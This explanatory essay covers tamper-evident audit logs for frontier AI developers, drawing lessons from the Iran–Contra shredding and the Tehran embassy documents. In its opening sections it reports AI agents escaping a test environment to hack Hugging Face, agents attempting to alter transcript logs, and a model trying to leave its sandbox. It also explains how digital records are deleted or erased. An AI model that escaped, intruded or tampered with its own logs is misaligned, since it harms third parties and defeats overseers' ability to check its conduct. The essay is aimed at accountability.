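# Shredded evidence and AI audit logs: what Iran–Contra, the Volcker Committee and the Tehran embassy suggest about tamper-evident records

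## Why it matters who keeps the records

An audit log is a dated, ordered record of events that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later check what happened. Banks log payments, and hospitals log who has opened a patient's file. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, log how a model was made, how it did in safety tests and what happened once people began to use it. A regulator, auditor or court that wants to judge one of these companies has few other sources of evidence. But the company runs the machines that store the logs, and it may have a good deal to lose from what they contain.

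The same problem arose with paper records. In each of three cases, the people who held the papers also decided to destroy them. In November 1986, as the Iran–Contra affair was coming to light, staff of the US National Security Council shredded some documents and altered others. The affair involved the secret sale of arms to Iran and the use of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. In 2004, the UN Secretary-General's chief of staff approved the shredding of files from his own office just as an inquiry into the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq was starting under Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank. After the US embassy in Tehran was seized in 1979, Iranians pieced together documents that embassy staff had shredded.

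AI developers are now in the same position, as the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that should have had no route to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was monitoring its own systems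 and did not depend on OpenAI's.

Outsiders who wanted records of what the agents did had to get them from OpenAI. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not released the logs, that the investigators had not seen all the models' output, and that they could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had begun using message boards in May. The two accounts are compatible, because the statement about redactions covers only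 what the investigators saw and wrote up, not what lay outside the dates and files available to them.

### Training, deployment and safety-testing logs

A training log records what went into a model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that it should link each training run to the dataset version, code version, settings and resulting model. The log should also record the computing used. An entry might read (this one and the two below are invented): "4 March 2026, 09:12. Training run 31 starts. Dataset version 7, code version 5e1c, 8,000 chips. Approved by head of pretraining." If the company later tells a regulator that it had removed certain material before training, the entry identifies which dataset to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds records of the filtering,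 including the rules that staff applied and how much data each rule affected.

A deployment log records which model version the public was using, the safeguards in force and the incidents that followed. An entry might read, "9 June 2026, 17:40. Model 4.2 replaces 4.1 for all users. Cyber-misuse filter version 12 on. Incident 88 still open." Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for such a log with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's reviewers have to find out which version of the model was answering, under what instructions and with whose approval, but the information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and email threads. The log need not hold every conversation. The proposal allows for short redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under tighter access.

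A safety-testing log should include the plan for each test as well as its runs and results. An entry might read: "2 May 2026, 11:05. Test plan 16, run 3 of 20. Model 4.2 tries to leave its sandbox; attempt fails. Transcript in file 7731." (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment for tests.) Without the plan, a company could carry out twenty runs and show an auditor only the twelve that went well. According to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, in adversarial experiments where the task had no other solution. An outsider can check that percentage only against a log of every run, including those in which the model made no attempt to escape.

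### Never made, destroyed, altered

Investigators can lack a reliable record because nobody made one, because somebody destroyed it, or because somebody changed it. These problems have different remedies.

In ordinary companies, the most common problem may well be that the records were never made. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the records needed to trace a decision are often scattered across tools or were never captured. In a possible example from August 2026, the Office of the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI, quoting press reports that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in some earlier tests. A month later Casar wrote that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied those cases. If the reports are right, the alerts those systems would have raised do not exist. Transcripts of the tests may still exist, since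 a monitor often reads a log that another program writes.

A destroyed record at least existed once, and other documents may mention it. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General makes use of this in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which orders OpenAI to produce documents about the July intrusion. For any relevant document that no longer exists, OpenAI must describe its contents, name its author and recipients, identify who was responsible for the destruction, and give the date, manner and reason. OpenAI can do this only if someone remembers or the deletion itself left a trace. Records may also be deleted without any intent to hide them. Many systems delete old logs on a schedule, and they will continue to do so after an inquiry has begun unless someone suspends the schedule.

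An altered file is harder to notice than a missing one, because it is where it should be and looks ordinary. Alabama's subpoena treats each version of a document, however slightly different, as a separate document and demands all the earlier ones. That works if earlier versions survive. Unlike in the paper cases, an AI agent may tamper with the record of its own conduct. Casar's letter cites the investigators' finding that agents had attempted to alter transcript logs. A developer therefore has to keep some logs out of reach of its models as well as its staff.

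The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records and warned of sanctions if it did not. Neither they nor Casar accused the company of destroying any.

### Integrity, completeness and authenticity

Integrity means that a record has not changed since it was created. Completeness means that every event that should have been logged was logged and is still in the log. Authenticity means that the record comes from the person or system named as its source.

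A log can have one of these properties and lack the others. If a developer runs twenty tests, logs twelve and never touches the file again, the log has perfect integrity but is missing eight tests. If someone enters an approval under a colleague's name, the entry is a forgery even if it stays unchanged for years. Most technical work has concentrated on integrity. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) makes this observation about the research literature and instead examines whether a log stays complete under real load, when a busy system can drop entries by accident. Ojewale and colleagues note that the check they describe shows a timeline is complete only "relative to the stored log", which leaves out whatever never reached the log.

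A record can be false even if it is authentic and its integrity is intact. This happens when an engineer enters a false test result under her own name in a log that nobody later alters.

A tamper-evident log lets someone who checks it detect a later change or deletion, but doesn't necessarily prevent one, as a tamper-proof log would. Anyone can break the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle, for example, but the next person will see that it is broken. Tamper evidence is usually the realistic aim for logs on a developer's own machines, because somebody at the company has to administer those machines and can overwrite what is on them. It works only if the person checking can compare the log with something the developer cannot also secretly change.

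### What a hash is

That something is often a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The software that Ojewale and colleagues built uses a standard method named SHA-256, which turns any input, from a single word to an entire AI model, into a string of 64 characters. Here are the first eight for two nearly identical inputs:

`hello → 2cf24dba…` and `Hello → 185f8db3…`

Capitalizing one letter changed the whole hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and the method is useful because finding a different input with the same hash should be impractical.

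Suppose a developer finishes a safety report in May and gives an auditor only its hash, so the contents stay confidential. In November the developer hands over the report, and the auditor computes its hash again. If the two hashes match, the report is the one that existed in May. If they don't, the auditor knows that the report changed, but not how or who changed it, and cannot recover the original from the hash. The same comparison can link one log to another. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* includes among its evidence a cryptographic check that the model version in public use is the one that went through safety evaluation.

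### Who will want to check, and why now

US regulators have already started demanding records from AI companies. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, ask for documents about security incidents and safeguards (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On the same day a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

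After its six days at OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough inquiry would require, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the chance to run the models involved and reproduce what they did (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). According to Mills's sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September. That figure includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Many had not become public, however, and there are too many to reconstruct from memory.

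Outside auditors are the newest group. In December 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

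How much such an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible. They recommended the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor who starts work in early 2027 will therefore probably have to rely on the company for much of the evidence, and will need a way to tell whether the logs are the ones its systems wrote at the time.

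## Iran–Contra: what was shredded, what was altered and what survived

The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the US president on foreign and military policy, ran the two secret operations behind the Iran–Contra affair. They sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, and they used some of the proceeds to help supply the Nicaraguan rebels, known as the Contras, although Congress had banned military aid to them. Walsh (1993) recounts in *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* that both operations became public in October and November 1986. Attorney General Edwin Meese then asked for an independent counsel to investigate and, if necessary, prosecute. Lawrence Walsh took the job that December.

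Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the NSC staff, ran both operations day to day. His secretary was Fawn Hall, and he reported to John Poindexter, the national security adviser. All three later described under oath what they had done to the records.

### Friday 21 November 1986

North had begun destroying papers some weeks earlier. In October, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a plane carrying supplies to the Contras, the CIA director told him to get rid of the ledger where he recorded payments to Contra leaders. North said at his trial that it was the only record he kept of that money, according to the Independent Counsel's chapter *United States v. Oliver L. North*.

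Early on 21 November, Meese telephoned Poindexter. Senior officials were giving conflicting accounts of an arms shipment to Iran a year before, and Meese wanted to find out what had happened. President Reagan agreed to an inquiry later that morning. After lunch Meese called again to say his staff would come to look at documents that afternoon or the next day, and asked Poindexter to have the right ones ready. Poindexter then told North. This account comes from Poindexter's sworn testimony to Congress, which Brown University hosts online. North therefore had several hours' warning, and the office under inquiry had to choose which papers to show.

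Several original documents in the NSC's central files indicated that North had broken the ban on aid to the Contras, according to the Independent Counsel's chapter *Fawn Hall*. He took them out, wrote changes on them by hand to remove that impression, and asked Hall to replace them with retyped versions. Hall testified, in a transcript also at Brown University, that he gave her three or four packages from System IV, the NSC's filing system for intelligence documents. She typed the changes and destroyed the originals that bore his handwriting, though she could not remember whether he had told her to.

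According to The Harvard Crimson's *Hall Testifies on Document Shredding*, Hall altered the text of five documents and was still copying the new versions and destroying the old ones when she broke off to help with the shredding. The idea of altering documents went back to 1985. In the Los Angeles Times' *North Testifies He Altered Data to Protect Reagan*, North says that Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, ordered it to hide what he and Reagan knew about the help to the Contras, while McFarlane says that North proposed it.

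Early that evening North opened the five-drawer safe in his office and began piling documents on top of the shredder. Hall fed them in, 12 to 18 pages at a time. She asked whether she should also shred the phone logs and the printed copies of his computer notes, and he agreed. She thought she had spent between half an hour and an hour shredding about a foot and a half of paper. New printer paper is about 250 sheets to the inch, so the stack could have held as many as 4,500 sheets. At one point the machine jammed, and a White House repairman fixed it.

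North played this down. He told Congress, in testimony hosted online by Brown University, that he had shredded that day as on any other, "but perhaps with increased intensity". He said most of the stack was phone logs and computer notes, which he regarded as his own. When pressed on whether the coming inquiry was a reason, he said he did not rule it out. Hall agreed that the logs and notes were shredded, but she also described North pulling documents from each drawer of the safe, and nobody can now check how much of the stack was each.

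Poindexter destroyed one document that probably mattered more than most of the stack. It was a finding, the paper by which a president authorises a covert operation. Reagan had signed it in December 1985 to approve, after the event, the CIA's part in a shipment of HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran that November. Poindexter said he had forgotten about it until his military assistant, Paul Thompson, brought it to him on 21 November 1986. He thought it would embarrass Reagan because it made the sales look like a simple trade of arms for hostages. He tore up the only known signed copy and put it in the burn basket behind his desk.

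### Four days before anyone secured the office

Meese's aides examined papers in North's office over the weekend but did not seal the office. North had assured Poindexter that no copy remained of a memo about the transfer of money to the Contras, but the aides found one. It was undated, apparently from April 1986, and set out a plan to send the Contras $12 million from arms sales to Iran, according to the Independent Counsel's chapter *Edwin Meese III*. North told Congress, "I thought I had gotten it all," but the best-known document of the affair survived because he had missed a copy.

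North also claimed that he kept shredding while the aides were in the room. The Los Angeles Times' *North Lied About Paper Shredding* reported that one of them, William Bradford Reynolds, denied this and that sworn testimony from North's deputy, Robert Earl, supported Reynolds, so North's claim looks doubtful. But McFarlane testified that North had told him over the same weekend that there would be a "shredding party".

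At noon on Tuesday 25 November, Meese told the press about the money. Reagan fired North, and Poindexter resigned. Brenda Reger was in charge of the NSC's documents and their security. That afternoon, four days after North learned of the inquiry, she secured his suite with the help of Secret Service agents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in *Were Relevant Documents Withheld from the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair?* (1989) that she had the locks changed and was the only person with the combination.

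Reger refused to let anyone take documents out without her approval. As she packed up the office, Hall, who was still inside, noticed the altered documents and the copies on her own desk. According to testimony at Brown University, Hall telephoned North and insisted in a whisper that he come back. She hid about 16 pages in her boots and in the back of her skirt, asked North whether he could see them, and left the building with him and his lawyer, Thomas Green. In Green's car she took the papers out. Green asked what she would say if anyone asked about shredding. "We shred every day," she said, and he answered, "Good." The NSC did shred paper every day, but Hall had never shredded anything like that amount.

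North also left with documents and his notebooks in his briefcase. In early December another of his lawyers returned 168 pages to the NSC, including copies of the memo about the money.

In November 1987, the congressional committees faulted Meese for not keeping records of his inquiry and not sealing North's office. Meese dismissed this as "after-the-fact criticism", according to NZPA-AP's *Poindexter, North interfered with investigations*. He had begun with a dispute over dates and discovered the transfer of money only during the weekend, so the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. But the Independent Counsel concluded that Meese was acting less as an investigator than as Reagan's friend and counsellor, and was building a case that Reagan had not known about the missiles.

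The FBI took joint custody of the papers in North's suite on 28 November. Other relevant White House and NSC files stayed unsecured until about 1 April 1987. The Senate committee did not find that anyone had tampered with them, but noted that the opportunity had existed for four months.

### The deleted computer messages

North and Poindexter also wrote to each other through the NSC's internal computer system. Poindexter, a computer expert, had set up a private channel called "Private Blank Check" that kept their notes from the rest of the staff. Between 22 and 29 November, North deleted 736 messages and Poindexter deleted 5,012, according to the Independent Counsel's chapter *United States v. John M. Poindexter*. The Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Erased 5,000 Computer Files, Jury Told* reports that the manager of the system's software told a jury North had deleted 732 of his messages on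 22 November alone, leaving one. It also reports that Poindexter was logged on for 15 hours on 24 November, starting at 4:30 in the morning, and left about 50 files when he resigned.

But the White House Communications Agency ran the computer, not the two men, and it routinely kept backup tapes of everything on the system for two weeks in case of accidental loss. When the affair broke, the agency held on to the tapes from 15 November onwards. Investigators could therefore recover every message that was in the two men's files in mid-November. Printed copies of North's notes were shredded on 21 November, so investigators probably recovered some of those from the tapes too.

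The tape of 15 November was due to be overwritten on 29 November, only four days after Meese spoke to the press. The Independent Counsel gives no date more exact than late November for the agency's decision to stop reusing its tapes. If the agency made a tape every day and kept each one for exactly two weeks, its oldest tape on 25 November would have dated from 11 November. The surviving tapes began on the 15th, which would then suggest that the agency stopped reusing them only around the 29th, the last possible day. Weekly tapes would also fit the dates, because 15 November was a Saturday. In that case the agency could have acted on the 25th, but the tape of the 15th might have been the only one from before the deletions.

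The tapes could not recover anything already deleted by 15 November. Poindexter told Congress that his policy had been to erase his notes, that he had apparently done it "the right way", and that he did not think North had. The two men had not realised that the old notes still existed. North's failure to erase his copies of their messages may have preserved notes that Poindexter had erased from his own files.

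Prosecutors relied on the messages at both trials. On 20 November 1985, for example, North sent Poindexter a computer note with details of the missile shipment to Iran. A year later Poindexter told the intelligence committees of Congress that no US official had known before January 1986 that missiles were on board. A chronology prepared by the NSC staff in November 1986 similarly claimed that officials had believed the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. North's first draft had been accurate on this point, but he testified that McFarlane had replaced the passage. Because the finished chronology was false from the start, checking it for later changes would not have exposed the lie, but North's 1985 note contradicted it.

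### How the alterations showed

One of the documents Hall retyped was a 1985 memo in which North discussed sinking or seizing a ship carrying weapons to Nicaragua. She used the NSC letterhead that was in the office in November 1986, which had not yet existed on the date shown on the memo. Hall acknowledged to Congress that this made the alteration obvious. The letterhead would not have revealed the change if she had used an old sheet.

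Other traces did not depend on the stationery. The Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder concerns a memo from North to McFarlane, dated 11 April 1985, on the Contras' spending and military plans. System IV had given the memo a number, and its computer index recorded the sender, recipient, subject and a creation date of 12 April 1985. The index also noted that the memo went back to the file on 1 May without a decision. A routing slip assigned two further copies to North and a fourth to James Radzimski, who ran System IV. Anyone replacing the memo without trace would have had to find every copy. The library lists two versions with the same date, one with slightly altered text, and a White House lawyer wrote a memo about the alterations in June 1987. The index alone could not have exposed the change because it did not record the memo's wording.

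The unaltered copies that Hall had carried out were also evidence. She first told Walsh's staff that she had removed only printed computer notes, but by late February 1987 she had admitted taking the copies too.

In July 1987, House investigators asked to see the originals of 11 System IV documents to look for forgeries, but they had no copies to compare them with. Reger covered the text with sheets of paper while they inspected the watermarks and letterheads. The inspection could show that someone had used the wrong paper, as Hall had, but not whether someone had changed the words on a sheet of the right age.

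### Documents that never reached Congress

North's trial in 1989 brought to light records that had survived but had not reached the congressional committees two years earlier. Senators noticed six among the published exhibits, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found a seventh. All but one concerned Honduras, covering incentives for its government to keep helping the Contras and a call from Reagan to its president. The other, one of the six the senators had noticed, was a memo of 30 October 1985 about reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua. An attached note, apparently by North, was about an airdrop of rifles to the Contras.

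The committee first suspected that someone had deliberately hidden the six Honduran documents, but it found no evidence of this. Copies had been in North's or McFarlane's files all along, and the White House had given Congress earlier drafts of four of them. The more likely explanation was how the FBI had searched. In the first search, agents looked for papers on arms sales to Iran, hostage negotiations and aid to the Contras linked to Iran or Israel. In the second, they used broader criteria from Walsh's office, which covered support for the Contras but did not mention Honduras. The agents regarded the Honduran papers as marginal to a criminal case.

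They were central for Congress, but nobody had checked that the FBI was searching for what Congress wanted. White House staff thought the agents were using a memo that combined Congress's requests with Walsh's, but the agents had never seen it. The committees accepted assurances that they were getting everything relevant and did not ask to see the criteria. In 1988, court orders sought by North's defence led to a further search, which produced about 15,000 new pages.

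The Senate committee did not entirely rule out that somebody had removed particular copies. In May 1989 the originals of three of the Honduran documents turned up at the Reagan presidential library in California, stapled together in a separate file of correspondence about heads of state. An NSC records administrator had kept that file for convenience, and apparently nobody had searched it, so until then the misplaced originals could have been mistaken for destroyed ones.

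The memo of 30 October 1985 was missing from the Senate investigators' files for a different reason. White House records listed it as number 199 in a delivery of 24 April 1987. The investigators had signed for the boxes but did not routinely check the contents against the accompanying list, so the receipt showed little more than that they had accepted some boxes. None of the six documents numbered 196 to 201 entered their files, and the same list included 16 documents that the White House had kept back for reading on its own premises. The committee thought it unlikely that number 199 had been delivered.

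Radzimski remembered seeing two System IV memos about the arms sales and the transfer of money, but nobody ever found them. A check of the System IV index turned up only one number without a matching document, issued to North or Hall in July 1986. NSC staff warned that people sometimes reserved a number and never typed the document, so even that gap did not prove that a memo was missing.

### The convictions and why they fell

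Walsh had to drop the central conspiracy charges against North because the administration refused to declassify material that the judge considered relevant to the defence. In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of the remaining twelve counts: helping to obstruct Congress, destroying and falsifying NSC documents, and accepting a home security system as an illegal gift. He received two years' probation, a $150,000 fine and 1,200 hours of community service. In April 1990 another jury convicted Poindexter of conspiracy, two counts of obstructing Congress and two of making false statements, and he received six months in prison.

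Both men had already testified to Congress under immunity, so prosecutors could not use that testimony against them. Walsh's team had avoided it, but witnesses at the trials had heard it, some of it on television. In July 1990 an appeals court set aside North's convictions by two votes to one, because the trial judge had not checked witness by witness whether North's testimony had influenced theirs. McFarlane then said that it had influenced his, and the case ended in September 1991. Two months later the appeals court overturned Poindexter's convictions on similar grounds, and also held that the obstruction law was too vague to cover his lies to Congress. The court did not base either decision on doubt that the men had destroyed records, and North had admitted the shredding at his own trial.

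### Destroyed, altered and withheld

These records failed to reach investigators in three ways. In the table, "withheld" means that a record survived but did not reach them when they needed it, whether or not anyone meant to hide it.

| | Record | What exposed the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | About a foot and a half of paper | Hall's testimony |
| Destroyed | The signed finding | Poindexter's testimony to Congress in 1987; for prosecutors, North's at his trial in 1989 |
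| Destroyed | 5,748 computer messages | Backup tapes that another agency held |
| Altered | Memos from the NSC's files | The letterhead, surviving copies and Hall's testimony |
| Withheld | Six documents on Honduras | Searches for North's defence in 1988 |
| Withheld | The memo of 30 October 1985 | A comparison of trial exhibits with Congress's files in 1989 |
| Withheld | North's notebooks | North's decision to testify at his trial |
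| Withheld | Notes by senior officials | Later searches by Walsh's office, in 1991 and 1992 |

Where no other copy existed, investigators depended on the people who had been in the room. Walsh gave Hall immunity for her evidence, and so gave up the chance to prosecute her. Relying on witnesses could also be slow. Walsh's staff could not listen to Poindexter's testimony to Congress, and in two and a half years no other witness told them that he had destroyed the finding. Thompson had said nothing about it, although North testified that Thompson had also watched Poindexter do it. Prosecutors had already indicted Poindexter by the time they found out, and they never charged the destruction separately.

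Some records survived but reached prosecutors too late. North's notebooks ran to 2,617 pages of calls, meetings and tasks, but he resisted subpoenas by invoking his right not to incriminate himself. Prosecutors received copies only when he took the stand, too late to make full use of them at the trial. They waited even longer for the notes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the White House chief of staff, Donald Regan, had taken at a meeting on 24 November 1986. At that meeting Meese said that Reagan had not known about the 1985 missile shipment. According to Walsh, several of those present, including Reagan, knew this was false. Walsh's office obtained the notes in late 1991 and 1992. By then, Walsh explained, witnesses said they could no longer remember, and the time limit for bringing charges had run out.

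## The Tehran embassy strips, and how digital records differ from paper

Seven years before Hall shredded North's papers, staff at the US embassy in Tehran hurriedly shredded secret files, and their captors put some of the strips back together. Cabinet's *Artist Project / Narrative of Sdurn* (2003) gives the usual version, in which Iranian students and carpet weavers rejoined the pages and the captured papers filled 77 volumes. Two of the people who did the shredding have given accounts that differ from the usual version in ways that affect what lessons can be drawn from it.

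### What the embassy staff destroyed

The students came over the embassy wall on the morning of 4 November 1979. Thomas Ahern ran the CIA station, the agency's office inside the embassy. Ahern (2023) recalls in *Iran, A Protracted Stay, 1979–81* that the station had two machines for destroying paper, a disintegrator that turned it into powder and an old-fashioned shredder that cut it into thin strips. He knew that a patient person could reassemble strips, so he and his assistant started with the disintegrator. It broke down after about a third of the papers, and they put the rest through the shredder.

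William Daugherty, one of Ahern's officers, fed papers into both machines. Daugherty (1996), in *A First Tour Like No Other*, agrees that the disintegrator jammed and describes the strips piling up on the floor of the station's vault. He thought about burning them, but expected the vault door to hold until the Iranian authorities cleared the building. The last papers went through around noon, and the embassy surrendered at 12:20. The station was supposed to keep no more paper than it could destroy in 30 minutes, but by Daugherty's times the job took at least an hour and a half.

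According to the CIA's *444 Days in Tehran*, Ahern believed nothing classified was left when he opened the door to the students. But he and his assistant had overlooked an envelope containing his report to the CIA director on the station's current operations. The rest of the embassy held far more paper than the station did. The political section had more than 24 safe drawers of files, the economic section about as many, and the defence attaché's office over 30. The embassy had flown the attaché's files to Germany after an earlier attack in February, then brought them back by July. The students captured many of these files whole.

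### Who rejoined the strips

Ahern writes that some of the students who guarded him also reassembled the shredded documents. The station needed these documents to keep in touch with its agents, and none gave an agent's real name. But one had enough detail for his interrogator to work out that it concerned a Tehran newspaper reporter. Iran later executed the reporter, and Ahern fears that the document led Iran to him. Ahern estimates that the interrogations lasted three or four months, so the students could read at least one shredded document by about March 1980. Neither he nor Daugherty says how long the reassembly took or how many pages the students recovered.

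The evidence that carpet weavers pieced the documents together is weaker than the evidence that student guards did. Heingartner (2003), in *Picking Up the Pieces*, attributes the claim to Malcolm Byrne of the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, who said that the captors laid the pieces on the floor, numbered them and brought in local weavers to match them. Byrne was speaking 24 years after the event, and Heingartner does not say how Byrne knew. Weavers may well have helped at some stage, since Ahern saw little of the work from his cell.

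The number of volumes is a poor measure of the reconstruction, because the series also reproduced files that nobody had shredded. An Iranian researcher, Beheshtipour (2026), in *Documentary Pathology of the US Embassy Documents*, puts the whole collection at about 11,000 documents, which filled about 70 volumes between 1982 and 1986. Other counts follow the series as it grew:

- 12 volumes by January 1982, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Iranian Documents*
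- 41 by February 1985, according to Bird (1985), in *The Captured Documents*
- 77 in the end, according to Masoumeh Ebtekar, one of the students, whom the Taipei Times (2016) quoted

Iran International, citing a Washington Post article from January 1982, reports that the captors seized and reconstructed hundreds of highly sensitive documents. If that figure covers all the rejoined papers, they made up less than a tenth of the collection, but the figure dates from early in the collection's publication. The volumes' publication dates also do not show how fast the captors worked. The CIA's *Iran*, an assessment from November 1981, concluded that they released documents at intervals to keep up public interest. Beheshtipour notes that some incomplete pages remain unpublished.

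### The Stasi's torn files and the DARPA challenge

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left far more paper to piece together. As the government collapsed in late 1989, its staff destroyed files until their shredding machines broke down under the load. They then tore paper by hand and stuffed it into bags to destroy later, but citizens occupied the offices first, and about 16,000 bags survived.

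Archivists have been rejoining these pages by hand since 1995. By January 2026, people had restored about 1.74 million sheets, wholly or in part, from some 600 bags, and software had restored about 91,000 pages from another 23, according to the Bundesregierung's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), a German government report to parliament. That is about 4% of the bags in three decades. At the same pace, restoring the remaining bags by hand would take roughly 800 more years.

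Even that is probably optimistic, because the archivists have concentrated on the easier pages. *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, from the Bundesarchiv (the German federal archives), says they can mainly restore sheets torn into halves or quarters. The South China Morning Post's *That's torn it* quotes a limit of about nine pieces a sheet, beyond which the human brain cannot keep up. The Bundesarchiv estimates that 400 to 600 million fragments remain, from 40 to 55 million pages, or ten to eleven pieces a page on average.

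A German research institute built a program called the e-Puzzler to solve this problem by matching scanned fragments. It worked in principle, but it never reached its target of rejoining at least 80% automatically, and the scanners could not handle the volume. The state paid about €6.5 million, or some €70 for each page restored, including the cost of developing the system. The archive ended the contract in January 2023. A search later that year found no supplier with a product already doing comparable work, and the government thinks that finishing the job by computer could cost tens to hundreds of millions of euros.

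The Shredder Challenge was a smaller and more controlled test. In October 2011 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published scans of five shredded documents and offered $50,000 to whoever could answer questions about their contents. The easiest had about 200 pieces and the hardest more than 6,000. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that more than 9,000 teams applied, 69 answered at least one question correctly, and one answered them all correctly. According to *Reconstructing Shredded Documents*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, the winners took 32 days.

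The winners' software proposed matches, and people chose among them and placed the pieces. The team also noticed a faint repeating pattern of yellow dots, which many photocopiers print to help investigators trace forged money. The dots served as a map of each page, though the team thought it would have won without them. It had to adapt its program to each puzzle and never built a general tool.

### Why strips can be rejoined

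A strip keeps part of the content, and its edge fits the edge of the strip next to it. If the blade cuts through the letter "o", each strip keeps part of the curve, and the two parts line up when the strips are placed together. People can then check the match by reading across the join.

Reassembly gets much harder as the number of pieces grows. A US letter page cut into quarter-inch strips makes 34 of them, so each strip has at most 33 possible neighbours. Cross-cut shredders cut in two directions, and Heingartner gives 1/32 by 7/16 of an inch as a common particle size. At that size, a page makes about 6,800 pieces, each with nearly as many possible neighbours. Many hold only a speck of ink, which could belong to almost any letter. Small pieces also scatter, whereas long strips from one page tend to stay close together.

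In 2003 a Houston company charged about $2,000 to reconstruct a cubic foot of strips, generally fewer than 100 pages, and planned to charge $8,000 to $10,000 for cross-cut paper. Shredding therefore protects a document only while reconstructing it costs more than its contents are worth to anyone. The students in Tehran had plenty of free labour and a strong interest in the papers' contents.

### What happens when someone deletes a file

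Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer deletes the transcript of the sandbox escape attempt, file 7731 in the invented test log from the opening section. On most computers, the system first removes the file's entry from an index and marks its space as free, but leaves the text on the disk. Recovery software can often find the text by scanning the disk directly. If new data has overwritten part of the file, the software may still recover fragments and join them by their content and format, which is the nearest digital equivalent of reassembling the Tehran strips.

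On a modern magnetic hard disk, writing new data over the whole file once makes the old text unrecoverable for practical purposes. The new data occupies the same physical spot, so there are no fragments to piece together. Copies elsewhere on the disk, such as a temporary file made by an editing program, may still survive.

Solid-state drives, which most laptops and many servers now use, cannot overwrite a small piece of data in place. If the engineer saves a blank version over the transcript, the drive writes it to a fresh area, marks the old area as stale and clears it later. Until then, a specialist laboratory may be able to read the old text directly from the memory chips. But when someone deletes a file, the operating system usually sends a TRIM command, which lists the areas the drive no longer needs to keep. Most drives then return zeros when anyone tries to read those areas, and erase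 them in the background. The erasure can happen within minutes, and it can resume when an investigator switches the machine back on.

Backups often matter more than anything left on the original drive. If the company backs up every night and keeps each backup for 30 days, a transcript deleted on the morning of 1 June is still in the backup of 31 May. That backup expires automatically on 30 June, and the transcript is then gone unless somebody has saved it elsewhere. In the Iran–Contra affair, the White House backups survived only because the agency that ran the computers stopped reusing the tapes.

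Cryptographic erasure is faster still. A company encrypts its logs, then makes them unreadable by destroying the key. Companies also use this method to protect privacy. A typical key is only 32 bytes long but can control access to millions of transcripts. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many to try. Every byte of the encrypted logs may still be on the disk, in the right order, but without the key they look like random data. The erasure fails if a copy of the key survives, if someone stored a readable copy of the logs elsewhere, or if the encryption was faulty.

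Digital destruction therefore tends to be all or nothing. Investigators either find another complete copy or, if every copy has been overwritten or cryptographically erased, have nothing to piece together. An investigator who suspects a deletion should first ask where else the data was copied and when those copies expire, because laboratory work can seldom make up for an expired backup.

### Paper and digital records compared

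| | Paper | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Usually few, though people lose track of some | Often many, on backups and connected systems |
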